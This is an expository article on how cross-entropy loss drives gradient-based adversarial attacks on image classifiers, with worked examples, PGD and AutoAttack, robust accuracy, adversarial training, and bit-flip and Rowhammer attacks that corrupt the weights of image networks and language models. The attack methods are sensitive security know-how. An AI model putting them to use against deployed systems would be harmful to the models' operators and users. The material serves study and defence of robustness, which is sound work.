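# Cross-Entropy Loss in Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks

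## The classifier, its loss and the attacker's problem

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly, usually too little for a person to see, so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Many such attacks use gradients. The attacker calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect a measure of error, then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error. That measure has usually been the cross-entropy loss, the function that the classifier's developers minimised during training. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judged neural networks still nowhere near as robust as human vision, more than a decade after researchers first described the problem.

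### From pixels to a loss

The attacker treats the classifier as a function with fixed weights. Its input is an image, represented as a list of numbers scaled between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. The function outputs K raw scores z_1, ..., z_K, called logits, one for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

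Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Every p_i is positive, and they sum to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the lecture notes *Training a Classifier*, Grosse suggests that "soft-argmax" would be a more accurate name than "softmax", because when one logit is much larger than the others, the function gives that class nearly all the probability.

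Cross-entropy then compares the probabilities with the truth. If y is the correct class, the loss is −log p_y, with the natural logarithm. Written in terms of the logits, this is

−z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

In the three-class example, if the first class is correct, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. The loss falls towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class, and rises without limit as that class's probability approaches zero. Grosse gives a loss of 4.6 when the correct class has a probability of 0.01, and 11.5 when it has a probability of 0.00001. Squared error, which he considers as an alternative, would give nearly the same loss in both cases.

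Training lowers the average of this loss over a large set of labelled images. The developers start from some initial weights, compute the gradient of the average loss (the list of its partial derivatives, one per weight), adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss, and repeat many times. The attacker begins after training has ended and the weights are fixed.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

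People had fooled classifiers before anyone tried it on deep networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a state-of-the-art network misclassify it. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack the same year.

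Szegedy and colleagues began with an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing. They wanted the smallest perturbation r for which the classifier would answer l when shown x + r, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is the network's own loss, computed as if l were the correct label, so it shrinks as the classifier gives l more probability. For a softmax network trained in the usual way, that loss is cross-entropy. The constant c balances the two terms, and a good value varies from image to image, so the procedure searches over c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates this as a search for the value that yields the closest adversarial example.

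Szegedy et al. (2013) searched for adversarial images with a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within range. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. Each adversarial image took a series of optimisations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that this computation had made training on such images impractical at the time, and proposed FGSM, a one-step method that needs much less computation.

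The attack worked on every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried. One small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64% on the MNIST handwritten digits. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images. On AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs, the average perturbation over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

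Random noise of the same size rarely does this damage, so an attacker needs a way to choose the disturbance rather than trying a few at random. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds.

### The constrained problem

In most later work, the attacker fixes a maximum perturbation size in advance, called the budget ε, and checks whether any perturbation within it succeeds, instead of looking for the smallest successful perturbation. This makes classifiers easy to compare, since they are all tested with the same budget.

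The size of a perturbation is commonly measured with the l∞ or l2 norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an l∞ budget limits each value separately and lets the attacker change all of them at once. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 budget limits the total, which the attacker can spread over many values or concentrate on a few. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l∞ size of only 0.03 but an l2 size of about 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms.

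Salvatore and colleagues say the most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an l∞ budget of 8/255, or eight brightness steps per value. Neither norm measures what people see, and researchers choose ε partly by looking at the perturbed images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read marked ballots, reports that perturbations were imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable from 16/255, and easy to detect at 32/255.

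With a budget in place, the attacker's problem is a constrained maximisation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set it out in essentially this form:

maximise L(z(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

Here δ is the perturbation, d is the number of values in the image, z(x + δ) is the list of logits for the changed image, and L is the attack loss, which should be large when the classifier is wrong. If the largest logit for x + δ belongs to any class other than y, x + δ is an adversarial example. This attack is untargeted because it accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, as the 2013 attack did, and usually minimises the cross-entropy towards that class.

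### Why the attacker needs a loss

The attacker wants the classifier to make an error, so the obvious choice for the loss L is a function equal to 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's true objective this way, but gradient methods cannot optimize this function directly.

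Grosse explains the difficulty for training, and the same argument applies to pixels. If the classifier gets an image right and the image is not exactly on the boundary between two classes, a small enough change to any pixel does not change the prediction. The error stays at 0, so its derivative with respect to every pixel is 0, and the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. On the boundary, the error jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

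Cross-entropy can change even when the classifier's answer does not. Suppose a small change to the image lowers the correct class's logit in the earlier example from 2 to 1.9 and leaves the other two at 1 and 0. The classifier still gives the right answer, so the error is still 0, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.41 to 0.44. The attacker can see from this rise that the step was in a useful direction. A few dozen such steps may be enough to change the answer.

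The training loss was also a convenient choice, because anyone with the trained model generally has the code for that loss and software that differentiates it. Goodfellow and colleagues differentiated the network's training loss with respect to the input, and much of the later work did the same.

Cross-entropy is still a surrogate loss, which Grosse defines as one that we trust less than the original but find easier to optimise. There is a good argument that the substitution is safe for training. Whenever the classifier gets an image wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so p_y is at most one half and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. An image with a loss below 0.69 is therefore classified correctly. An attacker tries to raise the loss and has no such guarantee, because the loss can be high while the correct class is still the most probable.

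### Access and the attack surface

To differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels, an attacker needs the network's architecture and weights. Security researchers call this white-box access, which NIST defines as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model beyond the outputs it returns to queries.

Few real attackers have white-box access, and those who do might not bother with gradients. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. The usual argument for studying white-box attacks is that they show how a classifier performs in the worst case. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,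 and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box access is the most common setting for evaluation because it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence.

Calling the loss an "attack surface" stretches a term from computer security. NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the attacks described here, that means the image input, since the attacker can change only the pixel values. The loss is not on the boundary, because a classifier in use does not need to compute it and the attacker computes it separately on a copy of the model. The phrase fits in a looser, geometric sense, since the loss plotted against the pixel values forms a surface with slopes that a gradient-based attack climbs.

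### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Researchers summarise a classifier's resistance to attack as its robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues define this strictly as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. One standard network in their experiments classified 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

Nobody can check every perturbation. Within an l∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 brightness levels, which allows about 10^3780 different images around a single photograph. Researchers instead run one or more attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right. This count includes both images with no adversarial example within the budget and images whose adversarial examples the attacks failed to find. The measured robust accuracy is therefore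 an upper bound on the true value, and a poor attack loss makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

The ballot study measured a robust accuracy of 0 for the image network VGG-16 under attacks with a budget of 64/255, but 0.453 with a budget of 255/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation that the smaller budget allows is also available under the larger one. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the image entirely. The attack at that budget must therefore have missed adversarial examples that exist.

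Most overestimates of robustness are harder to spot. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer, but NIST lists computational complexity among its limitations, so published robustness figures still rely heavily on attacks. NIST also notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against relatively weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones.

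Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning by the user, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for robust classifiers, later adopted it as its standard evaluation. Croce and Hein traced part of the overestimate to PGD, the most popular attack of the time, which takes many small gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one. They identified its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons it could fail.

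## Computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input

To raise the loss, the attacker computes the input gradient, ∇_x L, which contains the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value while the others stay fixed. Pixels affect the loss only through the logits, so the attacker can use the chain rule. For each pixel, this means multiplying the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit by the derivative of that logit with respect to the pixel, then summing over the logits.

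### From the loss to the logits

Written in logits, cross-entropy is −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the two terms are easy to differentiate separately. The first has derivative −1 with respect to z_y and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the softmax probability p_i. Adding them gives

∇_z L = p − e_y

Here p is the list of probabilities, and e_y is the one-hot vector of the correct class, with a 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) derives the same result by expanding the loss to first order around the logits.

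In the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the entry for the correct class is p_y − 1, which is negative, and the entry for any other class i is p_i, which is positive. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by lowering the correct class's logit or raising any other logit. De Brébisson and Vincent (2016) note in *The Z-loss* that the entries always sum to zero.

For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the entries of the gradient with respect to the logits are about −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Lowering the first logit by 0.1 raised the loss from 0.41 to 0.44, and the first entry accounts for nearly all of that rise.

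### From the logits to the pixels

The Jacobian J of the logits is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which z_i changes with x_j, so row i is the gradient of one logit, ∇z_i. Multiplying the logit derivatives by the transposed Jacobian gives the input gradient:

∇_x L = Jᵀ(p − e_y) = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

For a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, J has 30,720 entries, but the attacker never has to compute them individually. In a simple network, where the layers form a chain, J is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Backpropagation starts with the vector p − e_y and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of each layer in turn, from last to first, so the computer handles a single vector at each stage. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes this as one forward and one backward evaluation.

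Blondel and Roulet work through a network with one hidden layer. The forward pass multiplies the input by a matrix A₁, adds a constant vector, applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry, then multiplies by A₂ and adds another constant vector to produce the logits. To compute the input gradient, the backward pass multiplies p − e_y by the transpose of A₂, scales each entry by the slope of the activation function at the value it received in the forward pass, and multiplies by the transpose of A₁.

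The loss enters the backward pass only at the start, through its gradient with respect to the logits. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) write each attack step so that the attack loss sets a direction in logit space and the backward pass converts it into a direction in pixel space. Replacing cross-entropy with another function of the logits changes only the vector that the backward pass starts from.

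### The two-pixel example

A classifier with two pixels and three classes is small enough to work through by hand. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, called a bias:

z_i = w_i · x + b_i

The logits are linear in the pixels, so the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels is its weight vector w_i for every image. The image here is x = (0.5, 0.5), and its correct class is class 1.

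| Class | Logit gradient w_i | Bias b_i | Logit z_i | exp(z_i) | Probability p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.415 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.014 | 0.307 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.822 | 0.278 |

The logit for class 2 is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and for class 3 it is −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The logit for class 1 doesn't depend on the pixels and is always 1. The three exponentials sum to 6.554, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. Class 1 has the largest logit, so the classifier is correct, but by a small margin. The probability of class 1 is 0.415, so the loss is −log 0.415, or 0.880.

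The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are (0.415 − 1, 0.307, 0.278) = (−0.585, 0.307, 0.278). The next step is to multiply each by the matching entry in the Jacobian and add up the results for each pixel, here with unrounded probabilities:

- Pixel 1: −0.5853 × 0 + 0.3072 × 2 + 0.2780 × (−1) = 0.3365
- Pixel 2: −0.5853 × 0 + 0.3072 × (−1) + 0.2780 × 2 = 0.2488

The input gradient is therefore about (0.3365, 0.2488). Brightening either pixel raises the loss, and the first pixel has the larger effect. The sign step uses only the sign of each entry, so it would brighten both pixels.

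We can check the gradient by changing a pixel and recomputing the loss. Raising pixel 1 from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the logits to 1, 0.72 and 0.59, and the loss rises by 0.00343. Dividing by 0.01 gives a slope of 0.343, slightly above the exact 0.3365 because the loss curves upwards. With a step of 0.001, the estimate is 0.3372.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. While the same units stay positive, such a network is exactly linear, and its logits have the same form as those in the example above. Roth and colleagues measured how far CIFAR-10 networks depart from this linear approximation as the image changes. The approximation held well across the whole training perturbation budget for networks trained on adversarial examples, but networks trained in the ordinary way were much less linear. For ordinarily trained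 networks, the gradient at the original image can therefore be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget.

The last layer of a network is usually linear too. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a study of targeted attacks, contains the same calculation, with the output of the last hidden layer replacing the pixels and the last layer's weights for each class replacing w_1, w_2 and w_3.

### A weighted sum over the rivals

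Croce and Hein write the input gradient with a separate term for the correct class, as in the formula above. The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the rivals' probabilities. Substituting that sum into the first term gives a more useful form:

∇_x L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each rival now has one term, and each term has two factors. The factor ∇(z_i − z_y) is the direction in pixel space that raises rival i's logit fastest relative to the correct class's. The factor p_i is the weight on that direction. In the two-pixel example, the sum is

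0.3072 × (2, −1) + 0.2780 × (−1, 2) = (0.3365, 0.2488)

Brightening pixel 1 raises the logit of rival class 2 and lowers that of rival class 3, while brightening pixel 2 does the reverse. The two classes' contributions to the gradient therefore partly cancel, making it shorter than either rival's direction alone would suggest.

The weights depend exponentially on the logits. Two rivals whose logits differ by 0.1, as here, have nearly equal weights, in the ratio 1.11 to 1. A rival whose logit is 5 lower than another's has less than 1% of the other's weight. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, or 0.585 in the example, so the gradient equals 0.585 times a weighted average of the rivals' directions. As p_y approaches 1, this sum shrinks, and the gradient usually shrinks too. When one wrong class r has probability close to 1, nearly all the weight falls on r and the gradient is close to ∇(z_r − z_y).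 *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) covers this case in a region-by-region analysis of the cross-entropy gradient.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rearrange the same sum by rank. They start from what an untargeted attacker needs, which is for the largest rival logit to overtake the correct one. The difference between the correct class's logit and that of the top rival, the rival with the largest logit, is the logit gap. It is 0.3 in the example, where class 2 is the top rival. For three classes, with the correct class still ahead, the rearranged gradient is

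(1 − p_1) ∇(z_2 − z_1) + p_3 ∇(z_3 − z_2)

The first term points in the direction that closes the logit gap fastest. The second raises the logit of class 3 relative to class 2 and does not help class 2 overtake class 1. Their sum is 0.5853 × (2, −1) + 0.2780 × (−3, 3), which again gives (0.3365, 0.2488).

For pixel 2, the class 2 term contributes −0.585 and the class 3 term +0.834. An attacker who wants class 2 to win should darken the pixel, but the cross-entropy gradient favours brightening it because the class 3 term is larger. Brightening it could still cause a misclassification as class 3, but class 3 starts further behind, and the attack needs only one rival to overtake the true class. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2024) makes the general point that spreading the gradient over many rivals lets the attack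 explore several directions but makes it harder to concentrate on the best one.

### Adding to the logits and multiplying them

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, the loss or the input gradient. If the example's logits were 6, 5.7 and 5.6 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, every exponential would be larger by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and this factor would cancel in the softmax.

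The added amount can even vary with the image. Suppose the classifier adds x_1 + x_2 to all three logits. The logit gradients become (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3), so class 1 now appears to respond to both pixels. But the differences between the logit gradients are unchanged, and the rivals form uses only those differences, so the input gradient is still (0.3365, 0.2488). So the zero vector for class 1 in the table is a convenience and does not make the example a special case.

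*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) uses the same property in a proof about log-probabilities. Since log p_i is z_i minus log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the subtracted term is the same for every class, applying the softmax to the log-probabilities gives back the original probabilities. An attacker whose copy of the model outputs log-probabilities can therefore treat them as logits and get the same gradient.

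Multiplying the logits, however, can change the direction of the input gradient as well as its length. Doubling the example's logits to 2, 1.4 and 1.2 leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier gives the same answer. But the probabilities become about 0.500, 0.275 and 0.225, the loss falls to 0.692, and the input gradient becomes about (0.649, 0.350). Its first entry is now 1.85 times the second, up from 1.35 times, because doubling the logits also doubles the difference between the two rivals, which shifts weight towards class 2. Much larger multiples can make the gradient round to zero in floating-point arithmetic, even though the classifier still gives the same answers.

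### What the backward pass costs

The direct check on the two-pixel example changed one pixel at a time, which is called the method of finite differences. This method evaluates the loss once for the original image and once more for each pixel value, so it takes 3 evaluations for two pixels and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. The results are also approximate. A large change to a pixel adds error because the loss is nonlinear, and a very small change adds error because the computer rounds the loss.

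Backpropagation gives the whole gradient at once, without that approximation. Computing all the partial derivatives of a function takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function itself, however many inputs it has. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives this general result, known as the cheap gradient principle.

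Estimates of that multiple vary with the kind of function and how people count operations. Blondel and Roulet put it at roughly two for a chain of layers, for one forward and one backward pass. They also cite a 1983 theorem by Baur and Strassen that sets a limit of five for polynomials. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a typical figure of four to five, while *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives two to three and an upper limit of six. In that survey's timing test on a formula from fluid physics with 50 input variables, backpropagation took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, and finite differences took 28.6 times as long.

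The attacks in AutoAttack that use Croce and Hein's version of PGD repeat this calculation over 100 steps per run, with one forward and one backward pass at each step. Finite differences would need more than 300,000 evaluations of the loss for the same run on one CIFAR-10 image.

The amount of computation is also nearly independent of the number of classes, because the backward pass carries the combined vector p − e_y. Computing the full Jacobian would take a separate backward pass for each logit, or ten for CIFAR-10. An attacker who wants to compare the rivals' directions one by one needs those extra passes. Cross-entropy combines the directions before the backward pass begins, so the attacker can't tell from the resulting gradient how much each rival contributed.

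Memory is the main drawback. The backward pass uses each layer's input from the forward pass, so the storage required grows with the depth of the network. Checkpointing can reduce it by storing only some of the inputs and recomputing the rest. By Blondel and Roulet's formulas, a chain of 64 equal layers takes 63 layer evaluations if the computer stores all 64 layer inputs, and 2,016 if it stores only the original input. Storing the input at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, takes 192 evaluations with about six inputs in memory at a time.

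## Why the attacker changes the input and not the weights

An attacker changes the pixels because they can alter the input but not the weights. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. Both calculations start from the vector p − e_y and share nearly all of their work, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer changing one over the other.

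### Two gradients from one backward pass

At each layer, the backward pass produces the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Multiplying this by the layer's input gives the gradient for the layer's weights. In ordinary training, the backward pass can stop once it has the gradient for the first layer's weights. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) points out that computing the input gradient takes only one more step, from the first hidden layer to the input. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), likewise notes that the weight and input gradients share their chain-rule components, and one backward pass can compute both.

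The two-pixel example has a single layer, so the weight gradient is short enough to write out. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight that links pixel j to class i is the logit derivative for class i times x_j. For a bias, it is the logit derivative itself. With both pixels at 0.5, the nine derivatives are:

| Class | Bias | Weight on pixel 1 | Weight on pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
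| 1 (correct) | −0.585 | −0.293 | −0.293 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

The input gradient for the same image has only two entries, (0.3365, 0.2488). The weight gradient depends on the pixel values, so if pixel 1 were black, with a value of 0, the gradient for its three weights would be zero and a training step on this image would leave them unchanged. The input gradient depends on the weights, so the attacker could still raise the loss by brightening that pixel.

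Training moves the weights and biases against their gradient. Subtracting 0.1 times that gradient lowers the loss on this image from 0.880 to 0.805. The attacker moves the pixels along the input gradient, and adding 0.1 times that gradient to the image raises the loss from 0.880 to 0.898. In practice, training averages the weight gradient over a batch of images before each step, because one set of weights has to work for all of them. The attacker doesn't average, because each image can have its own perturbation.

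### Why the weights stay fixed

Someone who uses a deployed classifier supplies the image but normally can't change the model's weights. This is true even with white-box access, because editing a copy of the model has no effect on the classifier that other people use.

A perturbed image also affects only one prediction and leaves the model unchanged, while a changed weight affects every later image. In the two-pixel example, raising the bias of class 2 from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts its logit to 1.1, so the classifier assigns the image (0.5, 0.5) to class 2. It also switches to class 2 for every other image in which 2x_1 − x_2 lies between 0.4 and 0.8, except where class 3 has the largest logit. An operator could notice this by rerunning a few test images.

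The third reason is that robust accuracy measures how the deployed classifier behaves near each test image. An attacker who could change the weights without limit could make any classifier nearly always wrong, so the measurement would no longer distinguish a robust classifier from a fragile one.

Changing the input and not the weights is a choice of threat model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes specifying an "attack model" the first step towards any guarantee, and uses a set of allowed perturbations to each image. Another researcher could equally allow changes to the weights and set a budget for those.

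### Attacks on the weights

Some attacks do change the weights. Computers keep a network's weights in memory as bits, and a technique called Rowhammer can flip bits without writing to them. A program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, worked out which bits to flip by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each bit, following FGSM. Flipping a 0 to a 1 raises the loss if the gradient is positive, and flipping a 1 to a 0 raises it if the gradient is negative.

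The search by Rakin and colleagues goes through the layers one at a time, flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the loss and flips the bit back. It then makes the one flip that raised the loss most, recomputes the gradients and repeats. The loss can be the same cross-entropy as in an attack on the pixels. Rakin and colleagues used the unaltered network's outputs as the labels, so the attacker doesn't need the true ones, while *T-BFA* (2020) uses the true label in its objective.

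On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, flipping 13 of the 93 million weight bits in the network ResNet-18 cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance level. The search for those bits used a sample of 256 images. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The weights were 8-bit integers, so no single flip could make one enormous. With floating-point weights, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to break the network.

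On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is also chance level, whereas an attack on the pixels can reach 0%. Rakin and colleagues explain that an attack on the pixels fits each image separately, while a single altered network has to misclassify all of them. An altered network could still score below 10%. Rotating the ten classes' weights in the last layer would make the network misclassify every image it used to get right, but this would require rewriting the whole layer.

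Later versions target language models. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) scores each weight by the size of its gradient times the largest change that one bit flip can make without taking the weight outside its layer's normal range. One flip took Qwen3-14B, which has 14.8 billion weights, from 0.77 to 0.00 on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. Each of 40 different bits could push the model below chance when flipped alone. These figures are the best of three runs, each scored on 100 questions. When the attack could change only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases.

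The effect of flipping a single bit depends heavily on the model. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped the top 64 bits from Rakin and colleagues' search one at a time. In Mistral-7B, 44 of them cut MMLU accuracy by at least half, compared with 3 in Gemma-2-2B and none in Llama-2-7B. Rakin and colleagues' search picks bits to flip together, so flipping them individually is a harsh test of it. For 60 of the 64 bits that another search chose in Llama-2-7B, flipping the bit made at least 90% of the model's top predictions something other than one of the four answer letters.

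All of these experiments simulated the flips. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped real bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics processor. One flip cut the accuracy of the image network ResNet-50 from 80.26% to 0.08%. They didn't use gradients. They knew which memory cells were weak and moved the victim's weights around 50 times per model, so that each attempt damaged a different weight, then reported the worst result. Two of the four weak cells always lined up with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, and flipping that bit caused the drop in accuracy. The other two lined up with less significant bits, and flipping those did almost nothing.

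The attack needed much more than an image upload. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run code on the same graphics processor as the victim, and that the owner had turned off error correction, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flips. They recommended turning it on, but *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that a newer attack, GPUThor, casts doubt on that defense.

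### Adversarial training as a nested problem

A developer who wants a robust classifier has to use both gradients. Mądry and colleagues write the task as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation is training on the worst loss the attacker can cause for each image. Both levels use the same loss, usually cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue for a non-zero-sum version, in which the attacker and the trainer pursue different objectives.

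Adversarial training alternates between changing the input and changing the weights. For each batch, it finds a perturbation for every image, usually with PGD, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network this way on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture scored 95.2% and 3.5%.

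The procedure is slow because each attack step needs its own backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that training a similar network with seven attack steps per batch takes about four days on one graphics processor. Its faster method uses both gradients from every backward pass, one to update the weights and the other to update the perturbation. Since the perturbation needs several updates, the method trains on each batch several times in a row and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data.

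### Why the weight update can treat the perturbation as fixed

The training step differentiates the loss at the perturbed images as if the perturbations were constants, but the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which the update can ignore this dependence.

Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any δ in S can cause for one image. The theorem requires S to be compact, which a budget ensures, and the loss to be differentiable in θ, with a gradient jointly continuous in θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed.

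In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. The loss of a linear classifier is convex in the pixels, so its maximum is at one of the four corners of the allowed square. The highest loss is 0.940, at (0.6, 0.6), and the next highest is 0.915, at (0.6, 0.4). A small enough change to the weights alters both values slightly but leaves the first one higher. The worst perturbation δ* stays at exactly (0.1, 0.1), so treating it as a constant involves no error. When the maximum is inside the allowed set, δ* can move as the weights change, but the loss is flat there, so the movement has no first-order effect on the loss.

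Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points and that PGD finds only local maxima. They argue that training will practically never land on the non-differentiable points, and that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) is more cautious and notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is not solved exactly.

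Ties are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that when several perturbations attain the maximum, stepping against the weight gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, which doesn't imply that the opposite step lowers it.

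Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations A and B cause equal loss, with weight gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against A's gradient moves the weights in the direction (−2, −1). The loss at A falls by 5 units for each unit of step size, but the loss at B rises by 1, so the worst-case loss increases. Adding one third of A's gradient to two thirds of B's gives (0, 1), and a small step against this mixture lowers only the second weight, which reduces both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a method by Latorre and colleagues that mixes gradients in this way, taking a finite set of adversarial examples and looking for the best linear combination of their gradients.

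Near-ties are probably not rare, even if exact ties are. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around an image, they found many distinct maxima with very similar losses, and an ordinary training step could easily change their order. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in their training runs. The improvement that Latorre and colleagues measured came early in training, in networks with smooth activations and without batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. For networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they wrote that current theory cannot explain why.

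### Perturbing the weights during training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has the same nested form but perturbs the weights in the inner step. The inner problem is to find the small change v to the weights that raises the training loss most, and the outer problem is to minimise the loss at θ + v. SAM is meant to improve accuracy on new data rather than security. The idea is that weights in a flat region of the loss, where small changes raise the loss only slightly, generalise better than weights in a sharp dip.

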